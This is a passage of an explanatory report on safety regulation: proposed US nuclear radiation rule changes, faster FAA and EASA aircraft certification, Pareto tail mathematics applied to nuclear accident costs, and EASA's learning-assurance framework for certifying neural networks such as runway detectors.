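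The NRC argues that the present duty is too subjective and open to selective or inconsistent enforcement. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency considered just clarifying the word "reasonable" but decided that this would probably not settle the disputes. A consultant quoted in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) called the duty a "moving target". Kathryn Higley, who heads a national council on radiation protection, gave the example of a worker in full protective gear and a respirator, who moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which could do more harm than the small dose of radiation the gear prevents.

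The expected savings are modest. The NRC puts them at about $9.5 million a year for industry and under $1 million for state and federal regulators. Even if all the industry's share went to the roughly 95 operating US power reactors, each would save only about $100,000 a year. The draft analysis leaves out benefits the agency could not quantify. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects clearer rules to help mainly companies designing new, smaller reactors.

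The chairman also stresses that the dose limits are not changing, which is true of the main annual figures. But the NRC would let workers exceed some annual limits if their doses stayed below a limit covering several years, and it would allow case-by-case exceptions to public limits. McDermott reports that the NRC would also raise a separate threshold for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year. The NRC calculates that dose for a hypothetical person living at the plant's boundary and says real doses would be far lower.

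The worker limit is the weakest part of the proposal. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of no more than 2,000 millirem a year, less than half the American limit. According to McDermott, the NRC once declined to adopt the lower figure partly because workers were already receiving less than that. The duty to reduce doses probably helped keep doses that low, so removing it would weaken the agency's reason for keeping the higher limit. Higley suggests that the United States may need to adopt the international figure if it drops the duty.

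The proposal is also in tension with the linear no-threshold model, which the NRC would continue to use, according to AIP, which covers science policy. The model assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe. Under that model, cutting a worker's dose from 4,000 to 1,000 millirem removes three quarters of the added risk, yet both doses comply with the limit. The NRC and the industry's trade association expect doses to stay low anyway. They may be right, since areas with more radiation need more surveys and tighter access controls, which cost money. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists would rather improve the present duty, which he says already allows trade-offs between cost and dose.

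Current licensees could keep their existing programs, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). The NRC said in July that it expected to complete its radiation rules within months, but had not published a final version by early December 2026.

### Faster certification of aircraft

In June 2026 the FAA proposed changes to its standards for large airplanes. *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the agency wants to match more European requirements and rely less on exemptions, findings of equivalent safety and "special conditions", which it writes when a design has unusual features that its ordinary rules do not cover. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the agency would add frequently used approvals to the standards. Applicants would then no longer have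 to negotiate separately over features that were unusual 20 years ago and are now common. The FAA says the changes would maintain or increase safety.

Political pressure for faster certification grew in the fall. On September 30, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed difficult certification for the big manufacturers' lack of innovation and warned that China would beat the United States. The German report *USA wollen neue Verkehrsflugzeuge schneller zertifizieren* notes that the FAA was then holding back approval of Boeing's 737 MAX 10 over a software problem. Duffy argued mainly about competition and investment, and he did not show that faster approval would prevent accidents.

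A bill in Congress would require the FAA to publish a certification plan and the range of times that applicants should expect, though only for new kinds of aircraft such as electric air taxis (Ryan, 2026, *Congress Targets AAM Certification Timelines*). This would make approval more predictable without necessarily removing any technical test.

In Europe, EASA presented two simplification projects for helicopters on November 30, one on certification and one on operations. They followed a 2025 survey in which companies complained that the rules for helicopters were out of proportion to those for airplanes. AIN lists development assurance, human factors, electronic flight manuals and cybersecurity among the areas under review. EASA says it will not compromise safety standards. It could cut duplicate paperwork in development assurance without harm, but removing independent checks would weaken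 the main evidence that software is safe.

EASA and the FAA also want to reduce the work of validating each other's approvals. They plan to eliminate certain items that now receive special attention during validation and to extend simplified agreements for low-risk cases, which already cover small airplanes. This saves the most effort when the first agency's review was sound, but it gives the second agency fewer chances to find a mistake if the review was flawed.

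### Where short procedures can fail

Critics say short procedures fail when a system is novel, when it is closely coupled to other systems, or when the applicant's own staff decide how much analysis it needs. A good service record provides little evidence about a new function. An appraisal of one system may miss an interaction with another, and the FAA warns that several minor or major failures can combine into a hazardous one. All of these problems arose when Boeing underrated the hazard posed by a flight-control function on the 737 MAX.

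Poor installation can make an entertainment system dangerous even if losing the system would not affect safety. In 1998 a fire on Swissair flight 111 led to a crash that killed all 229 people aboard. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found a damaged electrical cable from the passenger entertainment system in the area where the fire most likely began, though it could not establish that this cable started the fire. A private company had approved the installation under authority delegated by the FAA. The installers had wired the system so that the switch for cutting cabin power did not turn it off.

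Defenders of simpler certification reply that a graded system is supposed to exclude such cases. Under the FAA's flowchart, a complex, unfamiliar system with a catastrophic failure condition gets full analysis, and even the shortest path requires engineers to confirm that the system is independent of others. The NRC's advisory committee will keep reviewing novel designs. They argue that spending less time on familiar valves gives regulators more time for new flight-control software.

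That reply is persuasive only if someone classifies the system correctly at the start, before the detailed analysis that might expose a mistake. Old designs with one new feature are the hardest to classify, because they are similar to the earlier design in almost every other way. Regulators who want shorter procedures should therefore be especially reluctant to delegate the decision about which systems qualify.

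### Neural networks under the simple and conventional test

A neural network could take the shortest certification path today if its failure hardly mattered. For example, a network that recommends films to passengers would need only an appraisal, however many weights it had.

For a more serious function, the applicant might argue that the network is simple at the level of the whole system. The FAA allows this kind of argument and gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can endanger an airplane near the ground. The system's software may be complex, but its possible failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the warning. A network that finds runways also has few possible failures. It can miss a runway, report one that is not there or put one in the wrong place. If the worst of these were a major failure, a qualitative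 assessment might be enough, especially if a separate conventional system could do the same job.

Engineers can't tell from a short list of failures how often each will happen, though. They can estimate a valve's failure rate from years of similar use. A network's past error rate is a less reliable predictor, because a new airport or an unusual snowfall may change it.

If a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the system must be conventional as well as simple. A runway-finding network is not currently conventional, because approved networks are not in common use for such work on large airplanes. That could change, since the FAA defines "conventional" by what it has already approved and airlines commonly use. After decades of service, a network with frozen weights, the same cameras and the same task might count as conventional. The applicant would have to show similarity again for a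 retrained version, because even small changes to the weights can alter the network's outputs on untested images.

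## The case that rare events dominate long-run losses

Advocates of simpler certification want regulators to rely more on service records. A record is a good guide to future losses only if the worst future loss is not vastly larger than those already recorded. People who believe rare events dominate long-run losses argue that some hazards fail this condition so badly that even the average loss has no stable value. They base their argument on Pareto distributions and the history of costly accidents, especially in nuclear power.

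### The Pareto distribution

Suppose an analyst counts only accidents that cost at least m. Under a Pareto distribution, the probability that the loss X from one such accident exceeds a larger amount x is:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index. If α is 2, one accident in 100 costs more than ten times the minimum, and one in 10,000 costs more than a hundred times the minimum. If α is 0.55, close to the estimate for nuclear accidents, 28 in 100 cost more than ten times the minimum, and 8 in 100 cost more than a hundred times the minimum.

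To find the mean loss, one multiplies each possible loss by its probability density, αm^α/x^(α+1), and integrates:

mean = αm^α ∫ x^(−α) dx, from x = m to infinity

If α is above 1, the integral converges and the mean is αm/(α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the integral grows without limit, so the mean is infinite.

Sorting losses into bands, each twice as high as the one below (m to 2m, 2m to 4m, and so on), shows why. Each step up doubles the size of the losses and multiplies their probability by 2^(−α), so a band's contribution to the mean is 2^(1−α) times that of the band below. At α = 2, each band adds half as much as the one below, and the total is finite. At α = 1, each of the infinitely many bands adds the same amount, so the mean is infinite. At α = 0.55, each band adds 37 percent more than the one below.

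*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) points out that distributions with infinite means can arise simply. If someone picks a number at random between 0 and 1 and divides 1 by it, the result exceeds 10 one time in ten and exceeds 100 one time in a hundred. The result follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1, which has an infinite mean. The average of many such results does not settle as more are added, because sooner or later a huge one pushes it up again.

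For a hazard like this, expected loss is also infinite because average severity, one of its factors, is infinite. Analysts can still use the median to describe a typical total loss.

### How the largest event comes to dominate

Among n losses, the expected number above x is n(m/x)^α. This number equals 1 when x is m × n^(1/α), and the largest loss is usually near that size. If α is below 1, the typical total also grows in proportion to n^(1/α).

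To see why, call the largest loss M. All the other losses lie below M, and their average is close to α/(1 − α) × m^α × M^(1−α). Multiplying by n and dividing by M gives the sum of the others as a multiple of the largest:

α/(1 − α) × n(m/M)^α

The factor n(m/M)^α varies from one set of losses to another, but it averages 1 when n is large. The others therefore add up, on average, to α/(1 − α) times the largest loss. Including the largest loss itself gives the expected ratio of the total to the largest event:

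1 + α/(1 − α) = 1/(1 − α)

Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, credits the theorem to Bingham and Teugels (1981). The theorem holds for any losses whose tail follows a power law with α between 0 and 1, even if the smaller losses follow some other pattern.

| Tail index α | Growth in the typical total when there are ten times as many events | Expected ratio of the total to the largest event |
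|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 316 times | 1.7 |
| 0.55 | 66 times | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 27 times | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 13 times | 10 |
| 1.5 | About 10 times | Keeps growing with the number of events |

At α = 0.55, the losses from all the other events add up to an average of only 1.2 times the largest loss, whether there are a thousand events or a million. Under a fixed tolerance per hour, ten times the use would allow ten times as many accidents, but the typical total loss would be 66 times as large.

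The last row behaves differently because its mean is finite. Nguyen also cites George O'Brien's 1980 theorem that the largest event's share of the total shrinks to zero only if the mean is finite. At α = 1.5, the largest of 1,000 losses typically makes up about 4 percent of the total, while at α = 0.55 its average share never falls below 45 percent.

### The costs of nuclear accidents

The best-known application of this mathematics to an engineered system is *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017), a study of nuclear accidents. Some of its figures differ from those in an earlier preprint (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015).

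For the preprint, the researchers searched published sources for events at nuclear facilities, including mines and fuel plants, and during transport that killed someone or did at least $50,000 in damage. They added up the costs of destroyed property, emergency response, cleanup, evacuation, lost production, fines and legal claims in 2013 dollars, and counted each death as $6 million. Because small events often go unreported, they based their statistics on events that cost at least $20 million.

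They found that the rate of such events per reactor fell from the 1970s on, dropped sharply after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and then leveled off. The published estimate is about 0.003 events per reactor per year, or just over one a year worldwide.

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the median cost of an event fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier. In the preprint, the median was $283 million for the 44 events before 1980 and $77 million for the 59 events after it. The researchers fitted a tail index of about 0.55 to the later group. A Pareto distribution with that index and a $20 million minimum has a median of $71 million, close to the observed $77 million.

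| | 2015 preprint | Published study |
|---|---|---|
| Events with a cost estimate | 174 | 175 |
| Current rate of events above $20 million | 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year | About 0.003 per reactor per year |
| Tail index | About 0.55 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Share of the largest accidents | Fukushima alone cost nearly 60 percent of the total | Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events |
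| Time in which an accident as costly as Fukushima has a 50 percent chance | 50 years | 60 to 150 years |
| The same for Three Mile Island | 10 years | 10 to 20 years |

A calculation shows where the published range comes from. At a rate of 0.003 events per reactor per year, 388 reactors would have an average of 1.16 events a year. If α is 0.55, the chance that an event costs at least $166 billion, the study's figure for Fukushima, is (20/166,000)^0.55, or about 1 in 143. An accident that costly would happen once in 123 years on average, with a 50 percent chance of at least one within 85 years.

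The "dragon kings" of the title are events too large to belong to the same distribution as the smaller ones. The researchers suspect that, past some point, failures set off further failures and the accident grows out of control. In the preprint's radiation data, the four largest releases form a cluster far above the sizes expected from the smaller ones. This is statistically significant (p = 0.04) but rests on only 15 releases. The evidence from costs is weaker, with p-values of about 0.1. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes from both kinds of data that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings. If so, a Pareto distribution fitted to ordinary accidents underestimates the danger.

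### Which accidents are worth preventing

On the published figures, preventing all 173 smaller events would have saved about a sixth of the total cost, because Chernobyl and Fukushima account for the rest. In a companion paper, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) use a larger list of 216 events and attribute about 94 percent of the total cost to the ten costliest.

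In *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, an article for a general audience, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) conclude that making moderate accidents rarer is welcome but not enough, because total risk will stay high until the most extreme accidents are virtually impossible. Their main example is the changes after Three Mile Island, which were followed by fewer moderately costly accidents but also by Chernobyl and Fukushima.

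Hofert and Wüthrich (2013), in *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, reach a similar view by considering insurance. No finite premium can pay for unlimited cover against losses with an infinite mean, so they advise the industry to focus on limiting the consequences of accidents rather than their frequency.

This argument counts only against measures that prevent moderate accidents and leave the largest as likely as before. A measure that halves the number of accidents of every size, including the largest, cuts the typical long-run total loss by a factor of 3.5 at α = 0.55. It isn't always obvious in advance which kind a measure is, because a large accident can begin as a small one. Wheatley and colleagues want the industry to publish more data on near misses for that reason.

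Severity scales with a top category can also hide how large the worst losses are. The international scale for nuclear events stops at 7, the level of both Chernobyl and Fukushima. The published study calculates that these accidents would need a score between 10 and 11 to match their costs. Aviation's catastrophic class has the same weakness in principle, because it has no upper limit on harm.

### Too few large accidents

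Critics can object that two or three disasters are too few to establish a statistical law. The usual standard error for a fitted tail index is α divided by the square root of the number of events, or about 0.07 for 59 events and α = 0.55. The estimate is therefore about six standard errors below 1, the value above which the mean is finite. This calculation assumes, however, that one Pareto distribution describes everything from a $20 million repair to a $200 billion disaster. Charpentier and Flachaire (2019), in *Pareto models for risk management*, caution that real losses are strictly Pareto only in the tail, above a threshold that may be very high.

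Using an older version of the same accident data, Hofert and Wüthrich estimated α at 0.56 from all 61 losses above $20 million, but at 0.79, with a standard error of 0.19, from the 19 largest alone. The second estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so the largest accidents by themselves do not rule out a finite mean.

No amount of data could completely settle whether rare events dominate long-run losses. Infinite-mean models fit several kinds of catastrophic loss better than finite-mean ones, according to *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024), but nobody can be sure that such a model generated a real set of losses. Longer lists of events help only a little. *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* covers 1,250 events, but nearly all the events it adds to shorter lists are minor, and the number of major disasters is the same.

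The argument doesn't depend on the mean being infinite, however. At α = 1.1 the mean is finite, but the largest of 100 losses would typically still make up about a fifth of the total. The objection that there are too few data therefore undermines precise forecasts, such as the return time of a Fukushima-scale accident, much more than the general claim that large accidents make up much of the cost.

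### Disputed costs

Estimates of a disaster's cost vary widely. Wheatley and colleagues put Chernobyl at about $32 billion in an article for a general audience, but a University of Sussex press release on their published study gives $259 billion. For Fukushima, Hofert and Wüthrich used an early estimate of $28 billion, about a sixth of the later estimate.

These disputes have little effect on the tail index, because the standard fitting method uses the logarithm of each loss. Multiplying Fukushima's cost by six in Hofert and Wüthrich's data would lower their estimate from 0.564 to about 0.555. Using logarithms also makes the index depend largely on the many moderate accidents, though its users care most about the few large ones.

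The share of the total that comes from the worst accidents is much more sensitive. In 2018 Wheatley and a partly different team rebuilt the accident list with the help of a nuclear engineer and official sources. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) describes the result as much better than the earlier data. For example, the team cut the cost of a 1982 accident at Chernobyl from $1.1 billion to between $10 million and $100 million. They raised the cost of Three Mile Island from $11 billion to between $110 billion and $225 billion, because the new total includes safety improvements that regulators demanded at other plants.

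Three accidents (Chernobyl, Fukushima and Three Mile Island) account for about 80 percent of the cost of all 870 civilian events on the new list. But Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost only about one and a half times as much as all the other events combined, compared with nearly five times in the published study. The better data still support the finding that a few accidents dominate the total cost, but the factor of five depends on what one counts as a cost.

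### Old reactor designs

Most of the accident record comes from reactors designed decades ago, as Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge in their companion paper. Their forecasts assume a fleet like the present one, dominated by second-generation reactors, and leave out any improvement since Fukushima.

Researchers disagree about how much the nuclear industry has learned. Rose and Sweeting (2016) counted past core melts, found one per 3,704 reactor-years and saw little or no effect of learning over time. But melts are so rare that counting them could easily miss a real improvement. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, used near misses instead. Analysts estimate the probability that each near miss would have led to core damage, add up these probabilities and divide the total by the reactor-years of operation. Ten near misses with a 1 percent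 chance each, over 1,000 reactor-years, would give an estimated rate of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years.

On this measure, the frequency of core damage at American plants fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island and is now below one in 10,000 reactor-years. This drop is better evidence of learning than a count of meltdowns, although the method depends on analysts' estimates and may miss rare events beyond what the plants were built to withstand.

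New designs might make the largest accidents less frequent too. In *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, Sornette and Ayoub (2022) attribute 95 percent of the risk to causes outside the plant. They calculate that designs focused on these causes could reduce accidents on the scale of Fukushima to about one per 300 years of operating the world's fleet. That would mean a 50 percent chance of one within about 208 years, compared with 60 to 150 years in the published study. This would be a real gain, but it would not eliminate the tail, and Sornette and Ayoub still find a Pareto distribution and a runaway regime in their data on near misses.

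### A limit on the worst loss

Every real loss has a finite mean, because no accident can cost more than the world is worth. Chen and Wang argue that infinite-mean models can still fit the available data better, and that if an analyst adds an upper limit, the results may depend heavily on the limit chosen.

The mathematics bears this out. Suppose no loss can exceed a cap L that is much larger than m. For α below 1, the mean is then approximately:

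α/(1 − α) × m^α × L^(1−α)

With losses capped at L, the mean is finite but grows as L^(1−α). At α = 0.55, raising the cap tenfold multiplies the mean by 10^0.45, or about 2.8. If an analyst's estimate of the worst possible loss could be off by a factor of 100, the resulting estimate of the mean could be off by a factor of about eight.

In the preprint, Wheatley and colleagues tried capping losses at one, ten and a hundred times the cost of Fukushima. With the lowest cap, nuclear accidents would cost an average of about $1.5 billion a year worldwide, with a standard deviation of $8 billion. With a cap ten times higher, the average would be about $5.5 billion. It rises by a factor of 3.7 rather than 2.8, which corresponds to a tail index of about 0.44. They see no sign in the data that losses cluster near a limit, and they suggest that an accident that made New York or Zurich uninhabitable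 could cost tens of trillions of dollars.

A cap eventually stops the total loss from growing faster than the number of events, but only after roughly (L/m)^α events, enough for some to come close to the cap. With a $20 million minimum and a cap ten times the cost of Fukushima, that is about 500 events, or more than four centuries at the present rate. Until then, the record looks much the same as it would without a cap.

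A finite mean can also make the risk look modest. The preprint compares its $1.5 billion a year with the price of a new nuclear plant, but spread over 388 reactors this is about $4 million each. The 2018 study of near misses estimated a higher cost of $10 million per reactor-year, assuming one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years at an average cost of $100 billion. According to the study, this adds only about 0.1 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, similar to the accident costs of renewables and several times less than those of fossil fuels. Bizet (2016), who describes the available assessments of nuclear risk as few and conflicting, estimates 0.17 euro cents per kilowatt-hour.

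Because rare events dominate the losses from nuclear accidents, the average accident cost depends on the least certain inputs, and the actual cost in most years will be far below that average. When a large accident does happen, the country where it happens bears most of the cost. Rare-event dominance doesn't show that nuclear power is too dangerous, or even that its average accident cost is high.

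### Where the argument applies

Other hazards besides nuclear power have a low tail index, and Chen and Wang collect estimates for many of them. *Not Normal*, an article on errors in scientific measurement, gives a range for power grids.

| Kind of loss | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|
| Cyber incidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | About 0.85 |
| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 |
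| Banks' losses from fraud, error and failed systems | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Power grid failures | 1.5 to 2 |

The hazards at the top of the table can all spread from a single event. A fire keeps burning as long as it has fuel, and malicious software can move from one company's computers to thousands of others. The argument is weaker for power grids, where an index between 1.5 and 2 means that the average eventually stabilizes, though large blackouts still contribute heavily to it.

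The case that rare events dominate long-run losses is weakest where the size of the system limits the harm. An airliner crash can kill the people on board, usually a few hundred at most, and some people on the ground. Suppose the smallest crash of interest kills two people and the largest possible one kills 1,000. Even if deaths per crash followed a Pareto distribution with an index as low as 0.55, the cap would start to limit the highest death toll after about (1,000/2)^0.55, or 30, fatal crashes. Large commercial jets had about that many fatal accidents (31) in the decade to 2025.

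A single crash caused about two thirds of the airline deaths that ICAO counted in 2025, so one event can account for most of a year's deaths. Over a decade, a single crash matters less. If Boeing had included the Air India crash of June 2025 in its ten-year total, that crash would have made up only 18 percent of the deaths on board. For airliner crashes, then, the average number of deaths is meaningful, and limiting how often crashes occur controls long-run harm reasonably well.

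Even in aviation, financial losses are less predictable than deaths. Chen and Wang note that Switzerland's solvency test for insurers uses a default tail index of 1 for some aircraft insurance, the boundary where the mean becomes infinite. This is a regulator's cautious assumption rather than a measurement, but a crash can lead to lawsuits and grounded fleets whose costs have no obvious connection to the number of seats.

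The limit on deaths, the number of people aboard one full airliner, also applies to each crash rather than to each cause. If 1,000 airplanes share a software flaw and the same conditions trigger it in many of them before anyone can ground the fleet, this common-cause failure could do far more harm than any accident on record.

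## Extending aviation certification to neural networks

A software flaw can be present in every aircraft in a fleet, so aviation regulators guard against such flaws by controlling how developers write and test the code. Some regulators and engineers want to extend this approach to neural networks by controlling how developers specify, train and check them. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (Werner, 2025) calls the existing requirements-based framework unsuitable for neural networks. EASA published the most developed alternative in a 2024 concept paper, intended to guide applicants until formal rules exist.

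### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA defines learning assurance as the planned, systematic steps an applicant takes to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalize to data not used in training, and be robust, meaning that small disturbances or unusual conditions do not disrupt its output.

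Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then up the right side from tests of small pieces to tests of the whole. EASA extends the V to a W because a neural network needs two rounds of verification. Developers first train and verify the network on powerful computers. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, since the conversion can change its behavior.

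A camera-based runway detector, for example, uses a neural network to draw a box around the runway in each image. Other software then calculates the aircraft's position from the box, so an error in the box can compromise the entire landing guidance system (*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, 2025). EASA studied a visual landing system of this kind with the Swiss company Daedalean, and the concept paper includes it as a use case.

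The 2024 guidance covers only networks whose weights are frozen before approval. EASA would not accept a detector that kept adjusting its weights in service. The guidance deals mainly with supervised learning, in which people label each training example with the right answer, and includes some objectives for learning without labels.

### Intended use and the human's role

The manufacturer first describes the intended use, which EASA calls the concept of operations. This document lists the detector's users, their tasks, the division of work between them and the system, and the situations they will meet, including ones in which the system performs badly. Conventional projects already produce one, but EASA wants it to be more precise because the intended use determines which images the developers must collect. For example, if the manufacturer assumes straight approaches but pilots also fly curved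 ones, the runway will appear at angles missing from the training images.

The intended use also determines the system's AI level, which depends on what the human still does. The definitions below are EASA's, and the runway examples are illustrations.

| AI level | The human's role | A runway detector at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Makes every decision and takes every action, with help in perceiving the situation | Outlines the runway on the pilot's display |
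| 1B | Makes every decision and takes every action, with help in choosing | Advises the pilot to abandon an approach |
| 2A | Oversees the system's actions under a fixed division of tasks, and can override them | Keeps the aircraft lined up while the pilot supervises |
| 2B | Shares tasks with the system in a division that can change during the flight, and can override it | Steers while the pilot manages the speed, then swaps tasks if the wind changes |
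| 3A | Safeguards the system, usually from a distance | Lands a cargo aircraft with a remote operator on call |
| 3B | Takes no part | Lands with nobody supervising |

More recent EASA documents add a level 0 for systems that process information in the background, without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision.

A system with a low AI level can still cause harm. A level 1A detector that outlines a taxiway instead of the runway could mislead a pilot in haze just before touchdown. At level 2 the pilot can override the system at any time, but this protects the aircraft only if the pilot notices the error in time. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system too much or too little.

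### The operational design domain

The manufacturer then defines the conditions in which the detector has to work. The operational domain covers the whole system and might specify daylight landings on paved runways with at least 5 kilometers of visibility. The operational design domain refines these conditions for the network and adds properties of its input images, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. One limit can depend on another, so the manufacturer might allow a low sun only when it is behind the aircraft. Developers may occasionally make the network's range wider than the system's, for example by training on images with 4 kilometers of visibility to improve results at 5.

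These definitions serve many of the purposes that detailed written requirements serve for ordinary software. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, considers the design domain crucial to the developer's case for the network. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned guide to EASA's latest draft, the agency calls the two domains a "proxy" for traceability. The proxy is a weaker check than traceability itself, which lets a reviewer of ordinary code work out what the output should be for a given input. With a network, the reviewer can confirm that an image falls within the declared conditions, but not that the network will handle it correctly.

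The most likely defect in the list of operating conditions is a missing condition. If nobody listed wet runways, the detector could pass every test and then fail on reflections. EASA wants specialists in the aircraft system and in the AI component to review the list for gaps, but it concedes that nobody can codify every background that might appear in an image.

### Data requirements

Reviewers check whether the detailed requirements for ordinary software are correct and complete, and they have to check a network's images and labels in the same way. EASA expects the manufacturer to set requirements for the data's accuracy, resolution, origin, labeling and protection against corruption. Each step from the original recording to the final image must be reproducible.

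To check completeness, developers can divide the design domain into cells and count the images in each. For example, 10 bands of distance, five of horizontal position, five of vertical position, four times of day and five kinds of weather make 5,000 cells, so 100,000 images would average 20 per cell. An empty cell reveals a gap, such as distant runways at dusk in haze. But the number of images needed grows quickly as conditions are added. Two more conditions with 10 bands each would raise the number of cells to 500,000, and the same 100,000 images would leave at least four fifths of them empty.

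Data must also be representative, meaning that conditions occur in the right proportions. A collection can have images in every cell and still have far too many taken in sunshine. Statistical tests can compare simple properties, such as altitude or brightness, with the values expected in service, but more complex properties of images are harder to compare. EASA, citing a European research project, says that assessing completeness requires several methods, chosen case by case, and usually a lot of expert judgment.

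Developers divide the images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare versions during development, and the test set for the final check. In safety-related applications, no image in the test set may appear in the other two. That rule is too weak for video if developers apply it image by image, because two frames a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture. Assigning all the images from a flight or airport to the same set would better test whether the detector generalizes.

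EASA prefers real test images, with synthetic ones used for situations that are hard to film. This is a demanding standard, given that LARD, a public dataset that researchers use for runway detection, consists mostly of synthetic images.

Labeling mistakes can be hard to find. If the labelers include the paved shoulders as part of the runway, the detector will draw its boxes too wide. It will still score well if the same team labeled the test images, because the test labels will contain the same mistake. Having a second team label the images, or comparing the labels with surveyed runway coordinates, could expose the mistake.

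### Training and model verification

Before training, the manufacturer records the network's structure, the learning algorithm, the initial weights and the expected results, and sets acceptable levels of robustness. These choices correspond to software design, and training replaces coding. If the manufacturer wants to rely on its training software as part of the evidence, it must first show that the software is fit for that purpose, much as it would for an ordinary development tool.

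A large gap between training and validation results probably means that the network has adapted to details specific to its training images. For example, a detector might find 99 percent of runways in its training images but only 85 percent in the validation images. Developers can also retrain the network from different initial weights. If the two versions often disagree, the result depends too much on chance.

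Model verification replaces code review and most tests of individual requirements. Measuring how much of the code the tests run is a central check for ordinary software, but it is of little use for neural networks. A typical image network performs nearly the same operations on every picture, so a single image may run almost all of its code.

Developers instead measure the network's errors on the test set, both overall and for separate conditions. A detector that finds 98 percent of runways by day but only 70 percent at dusk would average almost 97 percent if 5 percent of the test images were taken at dusk. Developers also add blur, noise or small shifts to the images and check that the boxes stay in place. For some networks and properties, mathematical proofs can supplement these tests.

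EASA also asks for generalization bounds, which limit how much worse the error rate could be in service than in development. One classical bound on this gap is:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training images, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension, d, measures how complex a set of patterns this kind of model can fit. If d is a million and developers have 10 million images, the bound is about 0.55, so the error rate could be up to about 55 percentage points higher in service than in training. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 124 billion images.

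EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data. Applicants can instead use the test results to calculate a bound that does not depend on the network's complexity. That bound is useful only if the test images resemble those in service.

Researchers are working on other kinds of evidence. The runway study on conformal prediction tests a method that uses held-out images to decide how much to enlarge each predicted box. Developers can choose the margin so that the box contains the whole runway in, say, 95 percent of cases, but again, this holds only if future images resemble the held-out ones.

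*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) examines a network's internal representations instead. The researchers trained a network to locate key points on runways, then split its representation of each image patch into simpler components. They argue that a network should at least separate content, such as the shape of the runway, from style, such as the lighting, and that its predictions should depend mostly on content. Checking for this could expose a detector that depended on the color of the surrounding grass, even if it had scored well in testing. The researchers describe their work as a first piece of such evidence, which suggests that the methods are still far behind what EASA asks for.

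### The target computer and the aircraft

Developers usually train a network with high-precision numbers on large processors. To make it fast enough for an aircraft's computer, they may round the weights or remove some of them. This conversion replaces the step of compiling source code. The manufacturer documents each change and then reruns the test set on the target computer.

A defect would appear as a difference between the two sets of results. Suppose the detector reports a runway only if its score is at least 0.50. An image that scored 0.503 during development might score 0.497 after rounding, and the detector would no longer report the runway. The manufacturer also has to measure delays, as it does for any airborne software. An aircraft approaching at 70 meters per second travels 14 meters in a fifth of a second, so a correct box that arrives late gives the wrong position.

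The last step, verification in the aircraft, stays largely the same. Engineers install the camera, the computer and the surrounding software, then check the complete system against its original requirements on the ground and in flight. They may find problems that did not appear in any image collection, such as reflections in the windshield. A camera tilted by half a degree would misplace a point 3 kilometers away by about 26 meters, even if the network were perfect.

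The W-shaped process also sends information back to the safety analysts. If the training team finds that the detector works only when the runway is at least 30 pixels wide in the image, it must tell the analysts that guidance will not be available farther out. EASA requires the manufacturer to pass on such new requirements and assess their effect on safety. It also asks for monitoring in service, since new cameras, markings or runway lights can gradually make the training images out of date.

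### Turning a system target into a model target

A fixed risk tolerance usually applies to a flight hour or an operation, but developers measure a network's errors per image. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to convert one into the other. Its example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi toward a restricted area. A camera films the way ahead, and a network checks each image for No Entry signs.

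A network with frozen weights always gives the same answer to the same image, but a failure probability still makes sense because the images vary. Pai adds up the probabilities of all the images that the network gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ P(x), over every image x with a wrong answer

The same network can therefore have a higher failure probability at a foggy airport than at a sunny one. To estimate that probability, developers need to know how often each condition occurs, as well as the limits of the design domain.

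Pai rates the severity of a missed warning as minor because pilots also look for the signs themselves, so the limit is one failure per 1,000 flight hours. Pai then uses a fault tree to allot part of this limit to the network and the routine that combines its answers. Together, they may miss a sign on no more than four flights in 10,000. Assuming an average of two signs per flight, Pai halves this figure to two failures in 10,000 taxi operations.

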